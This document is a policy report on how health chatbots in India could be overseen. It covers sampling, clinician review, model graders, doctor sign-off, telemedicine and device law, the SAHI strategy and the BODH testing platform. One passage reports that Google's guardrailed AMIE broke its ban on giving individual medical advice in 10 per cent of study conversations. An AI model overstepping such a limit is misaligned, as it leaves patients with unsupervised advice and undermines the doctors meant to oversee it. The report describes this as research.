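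A low overall error rate can also hide a high one for some users. Suppose a tenth of a service's messages are voice notes in Bhojpuri and 1 per cent of the replies to them are seriously wrong. If no other replies are seriously wrong, the overall rate is only 1 in 1,000. A service that wants the same guarantee for each language, or for each dangerous subject, needs a separate sample of 3,000 answers for each, and has to start again when it changes the model. ARMMAN's WhatsApp channel gets about 8,000 messages a month. A service of that size that reviewed 5 per cent of its answers, the share ARMMAN's doctors read, would need more than seven months to reach 3,000, and by then the model's developer might well have replaced it.

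Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 250 million answers a year would include 250,000 serious errors. A service can learn from sampling that it needs to correct a source or withdraw a model, but the correction rarely reaches the person who got the wrong answer. That may be acceptable for questions about diet or appointments but not for a baby with laboured breathing, so most proposals combine sampling with a way to pass urgent cases to a person.

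### Sending only some questions to a clinician

According to CataractBot's records, if doctors had seen only the questions the bot couldn't answer, they would have read 118 medical replies instead of 1,268, or 91 per cent fewer. But they would have missed 112 of the bot's answers they rejected, or 57 per cent of all rejected medical replies. Many of these needed only an extra detail, so safety would have suffered less than the share of missed corrections suggests.

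Another option is to pass on messages that sound urgent, but this depends on the software recognising them. Jha and colleagues' maternal health assistant recognised immediate emergencies well but was less reliable with cases that needed care the same day, and even the best models that Khullar and colleagues tested missed about a third of emergencies. A service could lower its threshold to pass on more borderline cases, and how low would depend on how many false alarms its nurses could handle. It could also ask the user a question or two about danger signs before deciding, which takes no clinician time.

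Sharma and colleagues suggest that nurses or trained counsellors check the answers first and send only risky or unclear ones to a doctor. The surgeons at Sankara had already begun to do something similar. They forwarded simple medical questions, such as what light meal to eat before surgery, to the patient coordinators, even though the software had correctly sent these questions to the doctors.

Nobody has tested how many mistakes such reviewers would miss. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites research in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect AI advice. The savings may also be modest, since in Rwanda a nurse's answer cost only 30 per cent less than a doctor's. Nurses would also need paid time for the work. ASHABot's supervisors did not have it, and they left most questions unanswered.

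Nurses might be more useful answering a telephone helpline than reading transcripts. A nurse who talks to a patient can ask how suddenly a headache began and hear that the patient is short of breath, which gives her independent information that a distant reviewer lacks. However, a helpline reaches only people who call or whom the software refers, and someone whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured has no reason to call.

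### Having another model do the checking

Rutunda and colleagues conclude that expert review is unsustainable at national scale and call for automated evaluation. A second model can grade every answer within seconds, at any hour, for a fraction of a cent. But it may share the first model's blind spots. In the Indian tests, GPT-4o overlooked gaps that native speakers noticed, and Gemini at first marked Indian guidelines as errors. If both models rely on a government document that contains the wrong dose, the grader will approve that dose.

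Automated grades are more useful for choosing which answers people should read. Suppose 1 per cent of answers are seriously wrong, and a grader flags a tenth of all answers, including 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Reviewers who read only flagged answers will find six wrong in every hundred, compared with one if they chose answers at random, so they will find six times as many mistakes in the same time. They still need to read some unflagged answers to learn about the 40 per cent of wrong answers that the grader missed.

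A model that grades a chatbot's answers also needs to be checked against human judgment. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes a chatbot for clinicians who treat long COVID and presents its model-graded scores only as signs that the approach is feasible. Six specialists are now writing reference answers and reviewing the chatbot's output, partly to calibrate the automated monitoring.

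### Delayed sign-off by a doctor

The most ambitious proposal has the model interview the patient but leaves all advice to a doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a Google system, guardrailed AMIE. The model takes the patient's history by text, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. A second component checks each message for individual medical advice and removes it before the message is sent. The model then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor later reads both alongside the full conversation, and either edits and approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

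The study used American clinicians and 60 scripted illnesses, with actors playing the patients. Two comparison groups, early-career doctors and a mix of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, conducted the same interviews as the model and were also barred from giving advice. The model asked about roughly 64 per cent of the danger signs on a checklist, while the human groups asked about 40 and 52 per cent. According to an automated grader, the model's first diagnosis was right in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the early-career doctors and 63 per cent for the other group.

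The supervising doctors added less than the design assumes. Their edits didn't improve the model's diagnoses in 93 per cent of cases, and made them worse in 22 per cent. Independent doctors approved of the supervisors' final decision in only half of the cases. Raters also found that the model broke the ban on giving advice in 10 per cent of conversations. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar way of working probably made the human clinicians look worse than they are.

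Supervision took about 40 per cent less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. A doctor with time for 30 text consultations could therefore supervise 50. This would help, but it wouldn't make up for the lack of doctors across large parts of rural India. Supervision might save no time compared with the brief visits at a busy public clinic. But those visits are short partly because doctors skip questions, and a consultation with the model would at least include more of them.

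This arrangement avoids one weakness of CataractBot, because the patient gets no diagnosis or treatment plan until a doctor has approved it, but she also gets no help while she waits. An answer the next morning is soon enough for a rash that has lasted a month, but the model would have to send a patient with chest pain to hospital at once. That is itself medical advice, so any real version would need an exception for emergencies. Checks at Sankara still took more than two and a half hours on average, even though doctors had agreed to do them and the software kept reminding them, and a patient who doesn't want to wait that long can ask ChatGPT instead.

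## Rules and institutions for oversight in India

In India, a doctor who approves a chatbot's advice is accountable to a medical council, which can remove her from the medical register for misconduct. If a chatbot advises patients without a doctor, no health regulator oversees the company behind it unless the product counts as a medical device. In February 2026 the central government published a strategy for AI in health care and launched a platform for testing such AI, but developers are not required to follow the strategy or use the platform.

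### The ban on counselling by AI

The rule that applies most directly to health chatbots is in the Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, which India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare published in March 2020. Under clause 5.4, platforms based on AI are "not allowed to counsel the patients or prescribe any medicines to a patient". AI may help a registered doctor assess or treat a patient, but the doctor must deliver the advice or prescription personally.

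Despite their name, the Telemedicine Practice Guidelines are law for doctors because they form part of the profession's code of ethics, as the Medical Council of India's *Frequently Asked Questions [FAQs] on Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020) confirmed. The National Medical Commission, which has since replaced the council, issued a new code in August 2023 but suspended it within the month and brought back the old one. Clause 5.4 appears to have stayed the same throughout. The regulator could change it with the central government's approval, without an act of parliament.

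It is doubtful whether the ban covers ChatGPT. The ban appears in a section about platforms that work across a network of registered doctors and let patients consult them. A chatbot with no doctors fits the wording of the ban but isn't that kind of platform. The penalty also doesn't suit it, because the regulator can blacklist a platform to stop doctors from using it for telemedicine, but this wouldn't affect a company without doctors.

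The ban also allows general information. The ministry distinguishes health education, such as messages about diet, vaccines or mosquito control, from counselling, which is specific advice to a patient about her condition. Clause 5.4 restricts only counselling and prescribing, so a chatbot may tell all pregnant women to take calcium and iron some hours apart. If one of them writes that she takes both and feels dizzy, a good reply would address her dizziness and suggest a blood test, but that is probably counselling. A chatbot that follows the rule can offer little more than the general information in a leaflet.

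Read strictly, the clause would also apply to some supervised services. CataractBot answers within seconds and a doctor checks the answer hours later, so the software has counselled the patient before the doctor's review. Google's AMIE system waits for a doctor's approval, but in India the doctor would have to communicate with the patient directly. After a first consultation by text, the doctor could prescribe only common remedies such as paracetamol and rehydration salts. The regulator doesn't seem to have enforced the clause against any service of this kind.

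### Medical devices and the maker's intention

Since April 2020, the legally binding Medical Devices Rules of 2017 have covered software that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The rules sort devices into four classes by risk, from A (lowest) to D (highest). State authorities license the manufacture of devices in classes A and B, while the central drug regulator licenses the manufacture of those in classes C and D and all imports. In March 2026, the government cited these licences when it told the upper house of parliament how it oversees AI in health care, according to Keekli (2026).

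Whether a chatbot needs a licence depends on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that sells software for finding tuberculosis in chest X-rays can't plausibly deny such a purpose, but the maker of a general assistant can say that it is not for diagnosis, even if millions of people use it that way. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as supporting professional care, which helps it make this argument, but launching a product specifically for health questions weakens the argument. In October 2025 India's drug regulator published draft guidance on medical software, which can explain which software the rules cover but can't extend them to other software.

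A licence brings duties that the makers of unlicensed chatbots don't have. The holder must report any serious unexpected harm to the regulator within 15 days of learning of it, and must get approval for major design changes. The approval requirement is awkward for a chatbot built on a language model, because the developer may replace the model several times a year. The regulator can take up to nine months to decide on an import licence, by which time the model in the application may be out of date.

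### Data protection, research ethics and consumer law

The main duties in the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 have not yet taken effect. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months, until May 2027, to obtain proper consent, secure people's data and report breaches. These duties will also apply to foreign companies that offer services in India. A new Data Protection Board can fine a company up to Rs 2.5 billion for poor security, but the fine goes to the government. The act also removes an older right to claim compensation from companies that handle sensitive data carelessly. In Kenya, by contrast, the data protection commissioner can order a company to compensate the person who complained.

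The act could make chatbots harder for teenagers to use, because it requires a parent's verifiable consent before an organisation handles the data of anyone under 18. Somshree Jana, who lives in a district of West Bengal where girls use the Disha Didi chatbot, told IDR that many households have only one phone and that a father may ask why his daughter is looking up periods. If the chatbot had to get his permission first, many girls would probably give up. The rules exempt clinics and health professionals when they are protecting a child's health, but a charity's chatbot may not count as either. Disha Didi reduces the problem by collecting little personal information.

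The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 ethics guidelines for AI call for human oversight, sound validation and clear accountability, but they are guidance rather than law. An ethics committee can refuse to approve a study that ignores them, so they affect trials of new chatbots but have very little influence once a product is on the market. Many committees are also not yet equipped to judge whether an AI study is sound, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026).

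Under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, a customer can bring a claim over a faulty service before a commission in her own district. But the act excludes free services, and most people use chatbots for free. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled, under an earlier version of the act, that if a hospital charges some of its patients, those it treats for free can also bring claims against it. A lawyer could argue that the same applies to a chatbot with paying subscribers, but no Indian court seems to have decided such a case. The argument wouldn't help someone harmed by a charity's chatbot that is free for everyone.

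### SAHI, the national strategy

The health ministry appointed a committee on 8 January 2026 to write its strategy, known as SAHI, and released it the next month. Its chair was Sunil Kumar Barnwal, who heads the National Health Authority, the agency responsible for the public insurance scheme and digital health records. The 12 other members included the head of the drug regulator, a Google executive and the president of an association of private health companies. None of them represented patients, nurses or ASHAs, although the committee consulted civil society groups.

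SAHI makes 32 recommendations. The most important for chatbots is to classify AI products by how much harm they could do, considering how independently they act and how many people they reach. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, closer human oversight and monitoring after release. Liability would fall on the developer, the deploying organisation, the service provider or the user, depending on who caused the harm. The recommendations don't mention chatbots and set no deadlines. The strategy is guidance, which the government calls "recommendatory" in the Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026).

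Two of SAHI's principles conflict when the user has no doctor. One requires that humans "always remain in control", while the other gives responsible innovation priority over caution, all else being equal. An official deciding whether to offer a chatbot in a district without doctors could cite the first to refuse it or the second to approve it.

The health ministry also agrees with the government's general 2025 AI guidelines that existing laws can deal with most AI risks and that India needs no separate AI law for now. But it accepts that the arrangements for health are fragmented, and it recommends guidelines for health AI. Until someone writes them, the classification by risk has no categories and no one to apply it.

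Monitoring also seems far from adequate, judging by the national telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, where software suggests diagnoses to doctors. According to SAHI, more than 282 million consultations have used these suggestions since April 2023. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, gives 282 million as the total number of consultations and says the suggestions helped 12 million patients. By that count, doctors used the software's suggestions in only about 4 per cent of consultations. The government can't judge whether the software is safe until it knows how often doctors use it.

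### BODH, the testing platform

BODH (Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI) is meant to show whether an AI product works on Indian patients before large numbers of people use it. The National Health Authority and the engineering institute IIT Kanpur agreed to build it in September 2024, according to ThePrint's *NHA, IIT Kanpur partner to develop open platform for comparing AI models* (2025). The health minister launched it in February 2026, but in May officials still described it as under development, according to Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026). No law requires developers to use it.

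Hospitals don't have to give their records to the developer, because the model runs where the data are and only the results leave the hospital. Developers can also train a model this way and take back the improved version without seeing any patient's records, according to Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*. The tests are designed to measure accuracy, bias, robustness and how well a model performs on unfamiliar data, The Tribune reports.

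The tasks made public so far have little to do with chatbots. IIT Kanpur held a competition connected with the platform in January 2026 and received 374 registrations. Winning categories included estimating a child's bone age and detecting cataracts, according to New Kerala's *IIT Kanpur Hackathon Drives Secure Health AI with Federated Intelligence Models* (2026). A second competition, in May, dealt with insurance claims.

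A chatbot is harder to test than a cataract detector because there is no simple yes-or-no answer to check. A good conversation depends on what the chatbot asks and whether the user understands the reply. BODH's design also suits models that a developer can install in a hospital, but OpenAI and Google run their strongest models on their own servers. To test those models, BODH would have to either send the companies patients' questions, which would undo its main privacy protection, or use questions written for the test. Using written questions is more practical, and Hamna and colleagues have shown that Indian health organisations can do it.

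### Three cases under the present rules

The table applies these rules to three uses of a model. The entries on liability are less certain than the rest, because Indian courts have hardly dealt with such cases.

| | Who must approve it | Who could be liable | Where a harmed patient can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot names a likely illness | Nobody, unless its maker intends it for diagnosis | The company | A consumer commission if the user paid, otherwise a civil court |
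| A charity's free WhatsApp service answers questions about pregnancy | Usually nobody by law, though a state partner may insist on a review | The charity and any doctor who approved the content or replied | The charity, the state health department, the medical council or a civil court |
| A tool drafts a prescription for a nurse | The device regulator for the software, and a doctor for each prescription | The doctor, the nurse, their employer and the software's maker | The medical or nursing council, a court, or a consumer commission if the patient paid |

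Suppose a man describes chest pain to a general-purpose chatbot. It suggests acidity, and he stays at home and has a heart attack. A medical council can't hear his complaint because no doctor was involved. In court he would have to show that the reply was careless, although nobody has set a standard of care for chatbots, and that a better one would have sent him to hospital in time. The saved conversation would help him show carelessness, but it wouldn't help much in showing that a better reply would have changed the outcome. The company would cite its terms of use, which warn against relying on the chatbot for medical decisions. Even if he won, he might have to enforce the judgment abroad.

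The second case shows how the 2020 guidelines can discourage oversight by doctors. ARMMAN passes questions its tool for nurse-midwives can't answer to medical staff, including doctors. If it did the same for pregnant women, its service would look more like a platform that connects patients with registered doctors, and the ban on AI counselling would apply to it more clearly than to ChatGPT. The charity could then reduce its legal risk by removing the doctors, but this would make the service less safe. An amendment could fix this by allowing chatbots to give individual advice based on approved content if they refer users with danger signs to a clinician.

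State health missions reviewed ARMMAN's tools before the rollout. They could insist on this as ARMMAN's partners, but no statute required it, so a charity that worked without the state could skip the review. If a family won a case against a small charity, the charity might also be unable to pay damages unless its partners had required it to carry insurance.

The rules are clearest for the nurse. Under the 2020 guidelines, she can arrange a remote consultation for a patient she has seen. She obtains the patient's consent and describes the problem, and the doctor asks for any missing information before deciding on treatment. He is as responsible for the prescription as if he had seen the patient in person, and prescribing without at least a provisional diagnosis is misconduct. Software may prepare a draft for him. If the nurse gave out a prescription drug based only on the draft, she would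 generally be breaking the rules, though the government allows some grades of health worker to supply certain medicines.

This arrangement protects patients only where a doctor is available to take the call. In Kenya, a clinical officer may prescribe in her own name and answers to her own professional council, so Penda's tool can comment on her plan without a second professional having to approve it. India's National Medical Commission Act of 2019 already allows something similar. The commission may license community health providers to prescribe specified medicines on their own in primary and preventive care, though doctors' associations campaigned hard against this provision. If licensed, these providers could use a model's assistance and take legal responsibility for their decisions in places where no doctor can be found.

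### The Pharmacy Council's warning

Farhat reports that on 25 November 2026 the Pharmacy Council of India warned against relying on AI to choose medicines, asked for strict rules and criticised unregulated online pharmacies. According to the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi, the council also said that people should take medicines only on the direct advice of a doctor or pharmacist. The council regulates the education of pharmacists and has no authority over software companies, so its statement is not binding on chatbot makers.

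Selling a prescription drug on a chatbot's suggestion is already illegal, but the law is hard to enforce because India has hundreds of thousands of chemist's shops and far fewer inspectors. The government could more easily ban a handful of AI companies from letting their chatbots name prescription drugs. But customers could still ask for whatever a neighbour recommended, and the same shops would sell it to them.

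In October 2026 the health ministry proposed requiring pharmacies and wholesalers to get the central government's approval before advertising prescription drugs, as manufacturers already must, according to IANS's *Health Ministry proposes tighter curbs on advertising of prescription drugs* (2026). If the draft becomes law, it might cover an online pharmacy whose chatbot promotes a particular brand, provided officials treat the recommendation as an advertisement. It wouldn't affect a general chatbot that sells no medicines.

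The council's advice to consult a pharmacist can be practical, because many villages without a doctor have a chemist's shop within reach. A trained pharmacist could ask how the customer chose the drug and what her symptoms are. But the person behind the counter is often not a pharmacist, and the shop earns money only if the customer buys something.

### Approval by level of risk

SAHI's main proposal is to make approval stricter as risk rises. The World Health Organization similarly advised governments to have a regulator assess and approve models intended for health care, as far as their resources permit. This advice appears in its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the class of AI that includes current chatbots.

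If the regulator judged products by how people use them, companies could no longer avoid scrutiny by calling a chatbot general-purpose. But the same chatbot answers both harmless and dangerous questions. If the regulator classified ChatGPT by its most dangerous use, it would have to regulate the chatbot as strictly as a life-support machine, and Indians could lose access for months while officials examined each new version. Classifying each function separately would be more workable. Explaining what anaemia is could need no approval, naming a user's likely illness could require evidence from Indian users, and recommending a prescription drug could require a licence.

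### Testing in Indian languages before release

Barnwal argues that systems trained on foreign data may fail in India because diseases, populations and medical practice differ. He wants developers to test products on Indian data before releasing them widely. Language is another difference, and nothing now requires a company to show that its chatbot understands Bhojpuri before it answers health questions in that language.

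Such tests could also run outside BODH. In August 2026 the research group AI4Bharat at IIT Madras and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform that evaluates AI in Indian languages, accents and dialects, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). Its listed areas are voice systems, language models, safety and cultural fit. Health is not among them, but doctors and health organisations could add medical questions.

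A large company could afford this testing. Reading 3,000 answers in each of India's 22 scheduled languages, at two minutes an answer, would take 2,200 hours, or just over a year's work for one doctor. However, no single doctor reads all 22 languages, and finding enough genuine health questions in Bodo or Santali would take longer than marking the answers. Since each new model would need a fresh test, a charity might drop the smaller languages, which would hurt the people the rule was meant to protect. A milder rule would let services operate in an untested language if they told users, in that language, that it had not been tested.

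### Compulsory incident reports

The public learned from a news agency that a patient at AIIMS had suffered bleeding after consulting ChatGPT and taking a painkiller. A doctor can report the bleeding as a side effect of the painkiller, but the report may not mention the chatbot. In its 2025 guidelines, India's electronics ministry proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which reporting would be encouraged but not required. A stronger version would extend the 15-day reporting rule for medical devices to every health chatbot above a certain size.

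Small organisations would have to spend time reporting incidents, and those that looked hardest for harm would seem the most dangerous. People also hide mistakes when they expect blame, as many ASHABot supervisors hid gaps in their knowledge. The regulator could encourage openness by not penalising prompt reports. It could also make comparisons fairer by publishing the number of conversations alongside the number of incidents, since ten serious incidents in ten million conversations is a much lower rate than ten in ten thousand.

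Incident reports would still miss a woman who stays at home because a chatbot wrongly reassured her and who never learns of the mistake. The WHO's 2024 guidance therefore also recommends compulsory audits by independent experts once a model is in wide use. The auditors would publish their results, broken down by user characteristics such as age or disability. In India, they would also need to break the results down by language.

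### A named clinician and a compensation fund

The 2020 guidelines require telemedicine platforms to publish the name, qualification and registration number of each of their doctors. The government could extend this duty to health chatbots by requiring each service to name one registered doctor who is answerable for it. A family could then complain to a medical council, as they would about any other doctor.

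But one doctor can't read every conversation, and if she accepted liability for every reply, she would take the blame for a company's software. Good doctors would refuse the job, or the insurance would cost more than a charity could afford. The proposal makes more sense if the doctor is liable only for what she controls, such as the approved content, the choice of cases to review and the decision to switch off the service after a serious error. The developer would remain liable for faults in the model.

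Neither kind of liability helps a patient who can't prove who was at fault. In its earlier guidance on AI in health, the WHO raised the possibility of funds that compensate people without such proof. If companies paid Rs 10 a year for each of 100 million Indian users, a fund would collect Rs 1 billion a year, enough for 1,000 payments of Rs 1 million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many people chatbots injure. Patients would still have to show that the chatbot's advice contributed to their injury, and a fund that paid too readily would give companies less reason to prevent harm.

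### Community review

SAHI recommends "participatory governance" to protect vulnerable groups, and the WHO wants developers to involve patients and health workers from the start of a project. A panel of local women, ASHAs and nurses could notice dangers that doctors miss when they check the medical facts. Jana's point about fathers and shared phones is one example, since a correct answer about contraception can put a girl at risk if it stays on the family's phone. A panel might ask for messages that disappear.

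Local reviewers usually can't tell whether a dose is right, so their approval can't replace a medical check. Meetings in several districts would also delay a launch by weeks, and the most confident people in a village may speak for everyone else. Reviewers should be paid, particularly ASHAs, who already do much unpaid work. Community-written tests such as Samiksha are a cheaper alternative because developers can reuse the questions for each new model.

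### A licence for AI to act alone

The most radical proposal is to license an AI to give medical care by itself within fixed limits. Khosla expects doctors' approval to become unnecessary within a few years, and parts of the United States have begun to experiment. In January 2026, Utah began letting a company's AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A doctor had already chosen these patients' medicines, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an AI would handle first diagnoses in a village without a doctor.

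The least restricted list of medicines in the 2020 guidelines is a possible starting point for India. Doctors may prescribe these medicines after any kind of remote consultation, and they include paracetamol, rehydration salts, zinc syrup, and iron and calcium tablets. A licensed chatbot could recommend them and refer every other case to a clinician. This would serve patients who can't reach a doctor even by phone, to whom the present rules offer nothing. It would require amending clause 5.4 and would contradict SAHI's principle that humans always remain in control.

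The main danger is a missed illness, and limiting the medicines doesn't remove it. Paracetamol is usually safe for a child with a fever, but a child who also has a stiff neck needs a hospital. A licensing test should therefore focus on whether the chatbot sends the right people to a clinic. It should involve real users, because the models in the Oxford trial did far better alone than when people used them. Such a trial could take a year or two. Supporters of open access will object that people already ask unlicensed chatbots the same questions, so the delay would hold back only the developers who chose to apply for a licence.

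### What states can require now

Health is a state responsibility in India, so a state government can set conditions for services it funds or promotes without waiting for national rules. Madhya Pradesh could require the developer of its pregnancy chatbot to test each new model in Hindi, report serious incidents within 15 days, name a responsible doctor and carry insurance. These conditions would put into practice SAHI's recommendation that public buyers consider safety when choosing AI products. They would also raise the price, and a poor state might receive fewer bids.

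A contract binds only the company that signs it, so a state can't use one to set terms for the general chatbots that women might use instead. The central government could regulate those chatbots by stating that a product counts as a medical device if its maker knows that many people use it for diagnosis, regardless of its terms of use. OpenAI publishes how many people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so it could not easily claim that it didn't know.
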